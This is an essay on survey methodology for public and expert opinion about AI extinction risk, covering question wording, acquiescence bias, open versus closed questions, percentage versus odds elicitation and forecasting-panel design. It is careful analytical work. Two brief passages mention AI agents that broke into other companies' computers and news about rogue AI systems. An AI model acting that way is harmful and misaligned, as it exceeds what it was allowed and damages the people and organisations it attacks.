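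Whatever changed between the two surveys seems to have mattered more than any of the rewordings. Among people who read identical wording, support for a pause was 69% in the first survey, shortly after the open letter came out, and 61% in the second. Respondents to the second survey had just gone through nine ways humanity could end, which should have raised support for a pause if this had any effect. Fading publicity for the letter and a difference between the samples are both plausible explanations for the drop.

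### Concern among liberals and conservatives since 2023

When pollsters repeat a question in the same words, they can track opinion over time without changes in wording affecting the results. YouGov has done this with concern about AI ending humanity. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were.

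The 19-point rise among liberals is too large to attribute to sampling error, and conservatives' answers to the same question did not change. Faulty wording might make both groups' figures too high or too low, but it would not explain why only liberals' answers changed. The term "AI" may also have brought different things to mind by 2026. In April 2023 it mostly meant a chatbot that had been out for a few months, and by 2026 it could also mean agents that broke into other companies' computers, but conservatives had seen the news about those agents too.

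If liberals make up about three in ten adults, a rise of 19 points among them adds only about 6 points to the national average. A newspaper that compared the two national figures might report a modest increase in concern across the country, when much of the increase had come from liberals.

Answers about the pace of AI may also have begun to divide by party. In a poll for *The Economist* from 29 May to 1 June 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of 5 points. In late September, AP-NORC found 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying the same, a gap of 22 points. Between the two polls, the heads of the leading AI companies asked for a slowdown and President Trump opposed one, so some Republicans may have taken their view from him.

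The share of Republicans who said "too quickly" was 12 points lower in the AP-NORC poll than in YouGov's, perhaps because the two pollsters' panels contain different kinds of Republican. The answer options are a less likely explanation. YouGov's party figures suggest that about one person in eight gave none of the three answers on pace, whereas almost everybody in the AP-NORC poll chose one. With fewer people undecided, the share in the AP-NORC poll should have been about the same or higher.

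## Agreeing with a warning, worrying about it and mentioning it unprompted

YouGov's repeated question can show whether concern about AI ending humanity is rising, but the level of concern depends heavily on how pollsters measure it. Between April and June 2023, pollsters measured Americans' opinions on this in at least six ways, and the share who seemed to take the danger seriously ranged from 4% to 59%.

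*US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) reports three of the six figures, from an April survey of 2,444 adults by the US think tank Rethink Priorities. Rethink Priorities found the 59% figure in June. The 12% comes from *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the latest report by the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that has surveyed awareness of existential risk ("xrisk") since 2022.

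| Survey, 2023 | People counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, June | Agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | 59% |
| YouGov, April | Are at least somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| Rethink Priorities, April | Worry at least a fair amount, in daily life, about AI's negative effects | 28% |
| Rethink Priorities, April | Think AI at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years | 22% |
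| Existential Risk Observatory, April | Name AI, unprompted, among the three likeliest causes of extinction | 12% |
| Rethink Priorities, April | Pick AI from a list as the single likeliest cause of extinction | 4% |

Opinion can't have moved this much in two months. Most of the range comes from differences in the questions' substance rather than their framing, but an article about how many Americans fear extinction by AI could cite any of the six figures.

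### Agreeing with the extinction statement

The one-sentence statement behind the 59% came from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, and many prominent AI researchers and industry figures had signed it. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

On 2–3 June 2023, Rethink Priorities showed the statement to 2,407 adults on Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies. It estimated how opinion varied with age, income, party and other traits, then used the results to predict how the whole adult population would answer. It estimated that 59% agreed with the statement, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. When it asked the same people whether they supported or opposed the statement, 58% supported it, 22% opposed it and 18% were neutral.

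The researchers randomised the order of the two formats and the direction of the scale, so the order of the options is unlikely to have produced the majority. But the near-identical totals are weaker evidence than they seem, because people who have just agreed with a statement will probably say they support it too, and a habit of saying yes would raise both figures.

People can agree with the warning while thinking extinction very unlikely, just as they can be concerned while thinking so. Rethink Priorities also cautions that those who agree may not support any specific policy.

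Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. In a follow-up survey, Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 new respondents to explain their answers, and sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed into themes, which could overlap. The most common theme, in 36% of them, was that other problems mattered more. Many of these people objected to the comparison in the statement. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Respondents also said that AI would not cause extinction (23.4%) or was not a threat yet (21.6%). About 5% thought AI could not cause harm, typically because it was not sentient or had no emotions.

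The 23.4% comes to about 80 people, or 7% of the full sample. More than 7% may have doubted that AI could cause extinction, because some doubters may have given a different reason for disagreeing or agreed with the statement anyway. But most of those who disagreed did not say that extinction was impossible, and some might have agreed with a version that left out nuclear war.

The comparison may also explain part of an age difference. In the June survey, people aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree. In the follow-up, 43% of the younger half of those who disagreed mentioned other priorities, compared with 28% of the older half. Many of the comments that did so were about climate change. Young people may therefore have rejected the ranking more often without being any less worried about AI. But people's explanations of their own answers are not always reliable, and Rethink Priorities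 did not weight this sample to match the population.

### How many points the agree-disagree format adds

Acquiescence could have inflated the 59%. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites Krosnick's 1999 estimate that the effect is around 10%. The most useful recent experiments are about political rumours and conspiracy theories. Like extinction by AI, these are subjects that many respondents will have given little thought before the survey.

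In a 2020 study published in 2023, the political scientists Seth Hill and Molly Roberts showed respondents either a claim, such as that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump, or its denial, chosen at random. If everyone had answered based on the content, the share accepting the claim would have matched the share rejecting the denial, but the share accepting the claim was usually higher. In *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026) reanalysed the data on rumours from the 2016 election and found an average gap of 14.7 percentage points, counting "not sure" as half an acceptance.

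The 14.7-point gap is about twice the effect of the question format. Suppose that a share *b* of people believe a claim, and that the pull towards agreeing adds *a* points to agreement with either version. Then *b* + *a* will accept the claim and *b* − *a* will reject its denial, a difference of 2*a*. Asking people whether they agree therefore raised apparent belief by about 7 points on average, if the pull is equally strong in both directions. The effect was much larger for some individual claims.

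Even 7 points may be too high for a good sample. After correcting a coding error, Cruz and colleagues found that acquiescence in the original data was strongest among people who reported a postgraduate education, the reverse of what decades of research would predict. They suspected that some of these people were lying about their degrees and clicking through the questions. In August 2025 they repeated the experiment with 2,193 people on the original platform, Lucid, and 3,036 on a more carefully run panel. The gap was 11.7 points on Lucid and 4.9 on the better panel, where it was unrelated to education. On Lucid, the reversed education pattern persisted even among people who had passed every attention check.

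Halving these gaps gives an effect of between 2 and 7 points. Subtracting that from the 59% who agreed with the extinction statement leaves between 52% and 57%, and adding it to the other side raises disagreement to between 28% and 33%. Even an effect of 10 points would leave agreement ahead by 49% to 36%. These estimates are rough, because people may be more or less likely to agree automatically with a statement about what the world should prioritise than with a rumour about the Pope. But acquiescence would have to be several times stronger than in these experiments to account for the difference between the 59% who agreed and the 28% who worried.

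No one appears to have published a direct test, in which a random half of respondents would rate a statement that the risk of extinction from AI should *not* be a global priority. The nearest substitute is Rethink Priorities' *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence wave 2*, an early 2025 survey in which about 2,800 adults rated several statements from −3 (disagreement) to +3 (agreement). The average was 1.2 for a statement that AI poses significant danger and −0.3 for one that developers should speed up AI to gain its benefits instead of focusing on the risks. If respondents had simply agreed with every statement, both averages would have been above zero.

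The two statements are not exact opposites, since a person can think AI dangerous and still want it sooner. If they were, these averages would separate opinion from acquiescence. They would imply a real lean of 0.75 towards caution and a pull of 0.45 towards agreeing, which give 1.2 for the first statement (0.75 + 0.45) and −0.3 for the second (−0.75 + 0.45). Because they aren't, some or all of the 0.45 may be opinion, but the calculation still suggests that the lean towards caution is more than an artefact of the format.

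Some respondents in the survey also saw a statement favouring attention to ethical problems, such as biased algorithms, over more speculative harms. People who agreed that AI poses significant danger tended to agree with this statement too, although it plays down the most severe dangers. Acquiescence would produce that pattern, but so would a general unease about AI, which is how Rethink Priorities interprets it. People who agreed with the warnings tended to reject the statement about speeding up, which supports the second explanation.

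Pollsters can avoid the problem by not asking whether people agree. Cruz and colleagues recommend showing people both versions of a claim and asking which is more likely to be true. Pollsters can also use item-specific questions, whose answer options name the thing being measured. Rethink Priorities' questions about worry and likelihood are item-specific, but we can't tell from their lower totals how much the format matters, because they differ from the agree/disagree questions in subject as well as format.

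### Support for a pause in more neutral words

In its April 2023 survey, Rethink Priorities also tested whether support for a pause in AI development depended on how YouGov had described the proposal. One of YouGov's versions mentioned that the open letter had more than 1,000 signatories. Rethink Priorities wrote only that "some" technology leaders had signed it, and added that others disagreed. With this wording, 51% supported a pause and 25% opposed it. Elsey and Moss report support of 58% to 61% for YouGov's versions.

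Elsey and Moss suggest that their more neutral wording may explain the lower support. That is plausible, but YouGov had also tried a version that mentioned critics, and 60% supported a pause. Support in the Rethink Priorities survey was 9 points lower. In that survey, 24% were neutral or didn't know, which is 4 or 5 points more than the share who took neither side in YouGov's version. If the neutral option attracted people who would otherwise have supported a pause, the answer options could explain about half of the 9-point difference.

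Rethink Priorities also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 70% said yes. Monmouth University had asked a very similar question in January and found 55% in favour. Since two similar questions produced a gap of 15 points, it is hard to be confident that wording caused the gap of 7 to 10 points between two different ones. The Rethink Priorities sample supported regulation more than Monmouth's did and a pause less than YouGov's did, so it was not simply more hostile to restrictions.

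Rethink Priorities' results differed most from Monmouth's on whether AI would do more good or more harm. Only 9% of Monmouth's respondents expected more good, compared with 48% of Rethink Priorities'. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which Elsey and Moss point out may bring a hostile machine to mind. Rethink Priorities also let respondents choose from more degrees of good and harm, so people who leaned slightly one way could say so. Either difference might explain much of the 39-point gap, but it would take a split-ballot experiment to show which one did.

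### Worrying in daily life

Elsey and Moss thought YouGov's question about concern mixed up how likely people found extinction, how terrible they thought it would be and how anxious it made them. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), a paper on using surveys in AI research and governance, likewise warns that choosing between near-synonyms such as "concern", "worry" and "fear" can change the results.

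Rethink Priorities therefore asked separately about likelihood and about how much people worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI on themselves and on society. In April 2023, 72% worried only a little or not at all. The remaining 28% is well below the 46% who told YouGov that month that they were concerned about extinction, even though people answering Rethink Priorities could count lost jobs and false information as well as extinction.

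The reference to daily life seems more important than the word "worry". It turns a question about what people think of a danger into one about how often it troubles them. The word itself is probably not the reason, because Monmouth also used it in early 2023, and 55% said they were very or somewhat worried that intelligent machines "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race", according to Rethink Priorities.

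Many people evidently accept the warning without worrying much about it. In June 2023, 59% of adults agreed with the extinction statement and 68% worried about AI at most "only a little bit". These add up to 127%, so at least 27% did both. The two answers are compatible, just as most people who want strict building codes in an earthquake zone probably don't think about earthquakes very often.

The share of people who count as worried also depends on which answers researchers include. In April 2023, only 27% of Americans chose "not at all", so a newspaper could have reported that nearly three-quarters worried about AI, but just 28% worried at least a fair amount. That share rose to 32% in June 2023 and 44% in early 2025, though Rethink Priorities found almost no change between the summer of 2024 and early 2025.

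Even so, the question is a poor measure of how many people fear extinction. In the April 2023 data, Elsey and Moss found that worry was more closely associated with expecting more harm than good from AI than with expecting extinction within 50 years. The 44% includes people who worry every day about losing a job to AI, but not those who calmly expect humanity to die out.

### Threats that people name themselves

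Both the agreement question and the worry question mention AI. The Existential Risk Observatory instead asks people, without mentioning AI, to list three events that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years", from most to least probable. The researchers count respondents as aware of the risk if they list AI, robots or computers, but not if they list only "technology", which is too vague. Each of the Observatory's surveys had about 300 American respondents from Prolific.

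| Date | Share listing AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| Later in 2026 | 34% |

With samples of 300 people, a difference between two surveys is unlikely to be chance once it reaches roughly 5 to 7 points. The rise from 12% to 15% could therefore be chance, but the rises to 24% and then 34% probably aren't, and the overall increase from 7% almost certainly isn't. The Observatory suspects that the latest jump reflects rapid progress in AI and news over the summer about rogue AI systems. It also thinks awareness may be rising faster than before, but that is harder to establish from five small samples.

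The 34% figure is less trustworthy than the trend. Prolific users may follow AI more closely than other Americans, so the figure may not represent the US public. The Existential Risk Observatory calls the method rough, says that some participants do not take every question seriously, and does not consider the 34% very meaningful by itself.

"Aware" is also a misleading name for what the question measures. When the Existential Risk Observatory published the 24% figure, one objection was that a person could know all about the risk from AI and still consider three other risks more likely. The reply was that this was true but probably mattered little, because few people have three other serious extinction threats in mind.

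British evidence suggests that the three-answer limit matters more than that. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities put nearly the same question to 1,452 adults in Great Britain and weighted the answers to represent the population. The great majority of respondents filled all three spaces. Climate change appeared in 58% of responses, nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction in 42%, pandemics in 37%, and asteroids and other cosmic events in 25%. AI appeared in 9%, just behind natural disasters. That figure leaves out anyone who would have named AI fourth.

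Limiting respondents to three answers can create differences between groups. Supporters of the right-wing party Reform tended to be the most likely to name AI, which puzzled the researchers because Reform had not mentioned it in its manifesto. One possible explanation is that these voters were less likely to name climate change and so had an answer left for AI.

In 2023, YouGov asked the British public a closed version of the question, letting people choose up to three threats from a list, and 17% chose AI. Comparing this with the 9% who named AI in Rethink Priorities' open survey understates the effect of the list. YouGov's respondents seem to have chosen about two threats each on average, while Rethink Priorities' respondents named three, so YouGov's figures should have been lower. Its figure for climate change was lower, at 38% compared with 58%, but its figure for AI was nearly twice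 as high. The year between the surveys probably doesn't explain this, because publicity about AI during that time should have made people more likely to name it in the later, open survey.

Perhaps many people don't think of extinction by AI until they see it on a list, and then find it plausible. Rethink Priorities also suggests that some people think of it but feel silly writing it down. The American survey of April 2023 offers slight evidence for this. In that survey, 9% of people thought AI at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years. Elsey and Moss asked the same people to guess what percentage of Americans thought so, on the theory that people will attribute to others a view they are embarrassed to admit. The median guess was 13% and the average was 18%, though people may just be bad at guessing what others think.

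Listing AI as an option does not guarantee a higher figure. The lowest figure, 4%, came from a closed question that allowed only one answer, on which 42% chose nuclear war. The number of answers allowed can therefore matter as much as whether people see a list. If everyone thought nuclear war slightly more likely than AI to end humanity, a question that allowed one answer would put AI at zero.

### Low salience and low belief

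Advocates of AI safety can reply that people may believe in a danger they seldom mention. Survey researchers call how readily an issue comes to mind its salience, and the salience of extinction by AI is low. In spring 2026, Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) recorded 1,087 adults talking about how they felt about AI. Their most common worries were lack of regulation, job loss and misinformation. The Existential Risk Observatory's question lets respondents name the cause but brings up extinction itself, and people mostly talk about other things when nobody brings it up.

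The poll by *The Argument* in which 27% of voters thought extinction by AI likely also measured priorities. Jain reports that only 6% of all voters put AI among their top two issues. Since 25% of voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, only about 2% thought it likely and ranked AI that highly. That is about one in fourteen of those who expected extinction, only slightly more than the share of other voters who put AI in their top two. Rounding makes these proportions uncertain, but most voters who ranked AI highly apparently did so for reasons other than expecting extinction.

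More than a quarter of voters said AI was likely to kill everyone, yet few of them treated it as a leading issue. They may have answered "likely" quickly because the question was unfamiliar, or they may have meant it but been thinking of the distant future. In April 2023, Elsey and Moss found that 9% of respondents considered extinction by AI at least moderately likely within ten years and 22% within fifty. A voter who expects it in fifty years may reasonably care more about this year's rent, and voters who can choose only two issues will usually choose ones like rent. So the poll's headline claim that these voters "don't care" goes beyond the evidence.

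People may also have psychological reasons for not thinking about extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) suggests that they avoid thinking about death and cannot relate extinction to anything in their own lives. In a test of messages on 1,063 people, existential risk had the least potential to mobilise them of any theme, in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most. The test does not show that avoidance explains the weak response to existential risk.

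The reply about salience is therefore right, but the higher, prompted figures still don't measure belief accurately. On Zaller and Feldman's account, people may sincerely state a belief that they didn't hold a minute before the pollster asked. Closed questions include judgements that people make only because someone asked, and open questions miss judgements that they would make if they thought about the danger, so neither gives the true figure.

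Salience and prompted answers are useful for different predictions. Salience is the measure to use for predicting whether AI will decide an election. Blue Rose Research (2026) found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance to Americans in January, although it had risen more than any other issue in the previous year. Prompted answers may be the better guide to how people would respond once events had made them notice the danger. Jain compares AI to abortion before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. Polls showed that ending the ruling was unpopular, but they gave little indication of how badly it would hurt Republicans once it happened.

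## Asking for the probability of extinction in percentages, odds and predicted votes

Words such as "likely" and "concerned" mean different things to different people, so pollsters have good reason to ask for a number when they want to know how large a risk people see. But the elicitation format, the form in which pollsters ask for that number, can change the answer far more than replacing "forbid" with "not allow" did.

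The most extreme example comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions. Between June and October 2022 it ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting events over a year or two. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave humanity a 6% chance of going extinct by 2100, and the median superforecaster 1%. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median was 5%.

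In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the institute instead asked respondents to fill in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of extinction. Before they answered, it gave them ten examples of probabilities, including the chance that a coin lands tails (1 in 2), that a person will die from lightning (1 in 300,000) and that a random newborn will become US president (1 in 10 million).

| Median among college graduates | As a percentage | As 1 in X, after examples | Ratio |
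|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100 from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The ratio of a 5% chance (1 in 20) to a chance of 1 in 15 million is 750,000. In a world of eight billion people, a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million deaths on average, and a chance of 1 in 15 million amounts to about 530. At the rate in the institute's example, lightning would kill about 27,000 of them. A government would make preventing extinction one of its main tasks if it believed the first estimate, but would worry about it less than about lightning if it believed the second.

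The graduates were fairly consistent about how the risk from AI compared with the risk from all causes. The median for AI was two-fifths of the median for all causes in the first survey and half of it in the second. Perhaps they had a rough idea that extinction was unlikely and that AI was one of the main ways it could happen, but no idea whether "unlikely" meant one in twenty or one in several million. If so, the answer format largely determined the numbers they gave.

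### Why the two formats might differ so much

One possible cause is that people tend to give percentages in whole numbers. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a million, and does not want to call it impossible, may write 1% and so overstate their view by a factor of 10,000. But this can't be the full explanation, because someone looking for the smallest whole number above zero would write 1%, not 5%. The graduates also gave much lower percentages, with a median of 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000, for extinction caused by AI by 2030. That is 300 times the chance they later gave, in odds, for the whole period to 2100, even though the chance by 2100 can't be lower than the chance by 2030.

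Another possible cause is that some people write 50% to mean that they have no idea. "Fifty-fifty" is a common way of saying this in conversation, and 50% is the middle of the percentage scale. These answers can raise the median even if it stays well below 50%. Suppose that 30% of respondents write 50% for this reason and everyone else gives a lower figure. The median of the whole sample is then the 71st percentile of the other answers (50 divided by 70) rather than their median. The odds format has no obvious midpoint, and the institute's list of examples described 1 in 2 as the toss of a coin.

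The examples may also have pulled the answers down. Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. Respondents who had just read about lightning and future presidents had numbers like 300,000 and 10 million in mind, and extinction must have seemed at least as unlikely as a baby growing up to be president. However, a percentage scale can also act as an anchor, by suggesting that the answer lies between 1 and 99. A commenter on the institute's announcement pointed out that people usually see percentages used for things like elections, which could go either way, and odds used for lotteries. The commenter also thought that 0.1% feels like a low estimate while "1 in a thousand" feels like a high one. If so, someone who wants to express "possible but extremely unlikely" would choose very different numbers in the two formats.

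Finally, people are bad at judging very small probabilities in any format. Morris explains that they usually treat the chance of an unlikely event as zero, but give it too much weight once someone asks them to think about it, as a survey about extinction inevitably does. Hardly anyone has practice in telling a chance of 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 10 million, and in the odds format respondents can type the two extra zeros without thinking. Some respondents may even have got the scale backwards and entered a larger X to express a larger risk.

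### An experiment that would separate the causes

The institute changed both the format and the list of examples at once, so its results can't show how much each change contributed. It compared only two of the four possible combinations of format and list.

| Format | Without examples | With examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 5% | unknown |
| 1 in X | unknown | 1 in 15 million |

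A two-by-two experiment could separate the effect of the format from the effect of the examples by randomly assigning each respondent to percentages or odds, with or without examples. Suppose that percentages with examples produced a median of 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000. Adding the examples would then have lowered the median from 5% by a factor of 1,000, and changing to odds would account for the remaining factor of 750, down to 1 in 15 million. If percentages with examples and odds without examples both produced medians close to 5%, neither change would matter much alone, and the drop would come from the combination. Researchers would have to compare the answers as ratios, because a fall from 5% to 0.005% and a fall from 5% to 1 in 15 million are almost the same size in percentage points.

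Readers of the announcement disagreed about what such an experiment would find. One expected the odds format to lower the answers even with very few examples. Another thought the examples mattered more and proposed testing this with two new lists. The first would give the rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for death by lightning. The second would give more common events as odds, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6) or death in a car accident (1 in 100 over a lifetime). If people who read the second list gave odds of 1 in a few hundred, the low median in the institute's survey would have been due more to the rarity of its examples than to the odds format.

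In September 2023, Morris described the institute's plans to test whether top forecasters contradict themselves when they judge tiny probabilities, and whether they judge them accurately in simulated worlds where researchers know the true chances. The institute was also testing new question formats. One idea was to ask only whether a risk is higher or lower than another, such as the risk of a lightning strike. Respondents would not have to produce a number, though the comparison could itself anchor their answers. In late 2025, a researcher on the institute's next large survey wrote that it included tests of framing and elicitation format, with results to follow.

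Even a complete set of four medians would not show which format is most accurate. Researchers can check a forecaster's 70% predictions by counting how many come true, but checking a claim about odds of 1 in 15 million would take many millions of similar predictions. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in episode #200 of the 80,000 Hours podcast that most of the evidence on how to ask for forecasts comes from questions whose true answer lies between 20% and 80%.

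### Whether experts' percentages are inflated too

Since the graduates' 5% became 1 in 15 million in the odds format, the experts' 6% might also shrink, as might the 5% that AI researchers typically give in large surveys of their field. A commenter on the announcement raised this worry and wondered whether, in "an alternate universe", the familiar statistic about AI experts would be odds of 1 in 50,000. The institute had asked only the public for odds.

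A member of its staff, replying in a personal capacity, said that the size of the effect had surprised everyone there, but thought it would be smaller in the tournament because most of the experts had already formed their views and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. The commenter agreed but said that even a much smaller effect would be enormous. If the change of format lowered experts' estimates by a factor of 10,000 and superforecasters' by a factor of 1,000, the experts' 3% for extinction caused by AI by 2100 would become about 1 in 330,000, and the superforecasters' 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000. Most of the apparent risk would disappear, along with the disagreement between the two groups.

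The tournament offers some support for the staff member's reply. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2030 at 0.0001%, or one in a million, so superforecasters were willing to give very small percentages. AI experts gave 0.02%. But the graduates had also given a tiny percentage for 2030, and their estimates for 2100 still fell sharply in the other format.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months, despite incentives to share their best arguments. This suggests that many participants held firm opinions about whether AI was dangerous, but they could have held these without having a firm probability in mind. The experts may also have had an anchor, since the tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates,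 four of which were exactly 5%.

Katja Grace, who leads the best-known surveys of AI researchers, answers the same worry in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Grace argues that a person whose real guess is 0.0001%, but who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1 and has no reason to enter 5. Grace concedes that many of the 0% and 1% answers may stand for guesses far below 1%, but argues that correcting them would not change the median and would hardly change the average.

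Grace's argument is a good one against rounding as an explanation, but it does not address anchoring. The graduates' median was also 5%, so by the same argument their answers would have seemed equally reliable. Someone who thinks extinction is "unlikely, but not absurdly so" could easily pick 5% on a scale from 0 to 100 without having any particular probability in mind.

Grace also points to the researchers who answered 10%, 50% or more. If 5% really means less than 1%, it is unclear what those answers mean, and it would be strange if many people sincerely gave figures above 10% while almost nobody sincerely gave one around 5%. This makes it hard to believe that everyone who answered meant a minuscule number. But the spread of answers does not rule out a general inflation, because someone who writes 50% may have no idea, and the scale could have raised all the answers together.

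Grace calls the institute's result "extreme and surprising" and knows of only one case in which it has been observed. Even if the effect were common, including among people who are good with numbers, Grace argues, researchers would still have to show that the lower answers are more reliable. This is a fair objection, because the institute's examples were hardly neutral. A respondent who has just read about lightning may understate a risk as badly as one given a percentage scale overstates it.

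Grace also argues that further thought should expose inflated estimates. If a few examples of rare events could permanently lower people's estimates, those who had thought about AI risk for years would have come across such examples and lowered their own. Yet researchers who have thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines give estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of researchers who have thought little about them. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who already consider AI dangerous have more reason to think about it. They also mostly discuss the danger in percentages, so they may never have tried to express it as odds.

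On balance, the replies make it unlikely that AI researchers who write 5% typically mean one in millions. They don't exclude a shift by a factor of ten or a hundred, which would matter a lot to anyone using the figure to set policy. A survey could measure the effect at little extra cost by giving a random half of the researchers the odds format.

Another approach is to give more weight to the extinction estimates of people whose short-run predictions prove accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk among the tournament's participants. Among members of the public, the more accurate forecasters did tend to give lower estimates. But many of the short-run questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, so anyone who habitually gave low numbers would have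 scored well, whether or not low numbers are right for extinction.

### Ranges, and a question about confidence

Surveys can avoid both decimals and odds by offering a list of ranges. Greg Kestin, of Harvard University's physics department, and Nate Soares, president of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did this at a public event at Harvard in March 2026. Soares gave a short talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote about advanced AI. Kestin then put counterarguments to him, and the audience asked questions. Attendees answered the same survey before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results.

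About 180 people attended. The first survey got 129 responses and the second got 113, and Kestin and Soares could match responses across the two for 89 people. The attendees were not typical of the public, because they had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title and 47% described their earlier exposure to the subject as "a great deal" or "expert level".

Attendees estimated the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". The median answer was 40–60% before the event and 60–80% afterwards. AI researchers who answered a nearly identical question in 2023 by typing any number had a median of 5%. Most of that difference probably comes from who attended the event, and some from the assumption that the companies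 would be largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares mention both, along with the use of ranges.

The ranges could have raised the answers, because five of the seven lie above 20%, which makes high estimates look normal. The middle range, 40–60%, was also labelled "roughly a coin flip", which makes it a natural choice for people with no idea. Someone who thinks the chance is 4% has to tick the same box as someone who thinks it is 1 in 15 million, so the answers cannot show the differences that the institute found among college graduates. The attendees' concern was still real, since 93% agreed before the event that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and acquiescence alone could not produce a figure that high.

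Kestin and Soares also asked people how confident they were in their estimate. The five possible answers ranged from a "pure guess" to complete confidence, described as a "firm, unchangeable view". Before the event, only 17% were very or completely confident. Few surveys of extinction risk ask this question. The answers show that most respondents put little weight on their own numbers, even in an audience that knew the subject unusually well.

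The paper does not report what share of people chose "pure guess". Average confidence before the event was 2.72 out of 5, and 17% of people were in the top two categories, so the share could be anywhere from zero to about 30%. Breaking down the probability estimates by confidence would show whether the guessers gathered in the coin-flip range, as they should if people often answer "50%" when they have no idea.

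How confident people are in an answer doesn't prove whether they had an opinion before anyone asked. Someone who has studied AI for ten years can have a long-held opinion and still reasonably be unsure whether AI will destroy humanity. People can also become confident quickly. After about an hour of talk and discussion, the share who were very or completely confident had risen to 28%, and average confidence rose most among people who had previously heard only a little about the subject.

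Before the event, newcomers and experts gave similar probabilities, but the changes in their estimates show that the newcomers held their opinions less firmly. After the event, 60% of the 15 people who had heard only a little chose a higher range, compared with 22% of the 32 who had heard a great deal and none of the 10 self-described experts, two of whom chose a lower one.

The pattern does not fit Converse's model of random answers, since 29 of the 35 people who changed their answer moved up, the direction Soares had argued for. They may have been persuaded, or they may have felt a higher number was expected of them. In either case, many people who had no difficulty ticking a range ticked a different one an hour later.

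### Predicted votes reported as probabilities

The institute's next large project was the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in June 2025 and surveys more than 300 experts, as well as superforecasters and members of the public, about AI every month. In November 2025 the institute announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of "slow" progress. But the survey had asked for a predicted vote rather than a probability. It described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as "best matching the general level of AI progress". Yarrow Bouchard pointed out the mismatch in a forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025).

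A predicted share of votes is not a probability. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote, to take Bouchard's comparison, may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. The panel's question has the same problem. Suppose that a panelist called Maria thinks there is a 10% chance of rapid progress. She expects the panel to be divided whatever happens, because AI may race ahead in some fields and lag in others. If progress really is rapid, she expects 80% of panelists to say so. If it isn't, she expects 15% to choose "rapid" anyway. The average share she should predict is

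0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.215

or about 22%, more than twice the probability she gives to rapid progress.

In general, if *p* is the probability of rapid progress, *a* is the share who will choose "rapid" if it happens and *b* is the share who will choose it if it doesn't, the expected share is

*s* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

and so *p* = (*s* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*). With Maria's values of *a* and *b*, a predicted share of 23% corresponds to a 12% chance of rapid progress. A panelist who expects shares of 60% and 5% instead could predict the same 23% while believing that the chance is 33%. The predicted share is guaranteed to equal the probability only if the panel will be unanimous and right.

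Even then, respondents would have to report an average. Bouchard imagined asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. They will presumably all agree, so the true answer will be close to 0% or 100%. Someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely might sensibly answer 100%, the most likely outcome, or 51%, the average. Similarly, Maria is fairly sure that progress won't be rapid, so she might answer 15%, the share she expects in that case.

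At least one of the panel's forecasters had read the question another way, as asking for the chance that a scenario would get the most votes. Maria would answer 10% if she read it that way. She could therefore answer 10%, 15% or 22% with the same view of AI, depending on how she read the question.

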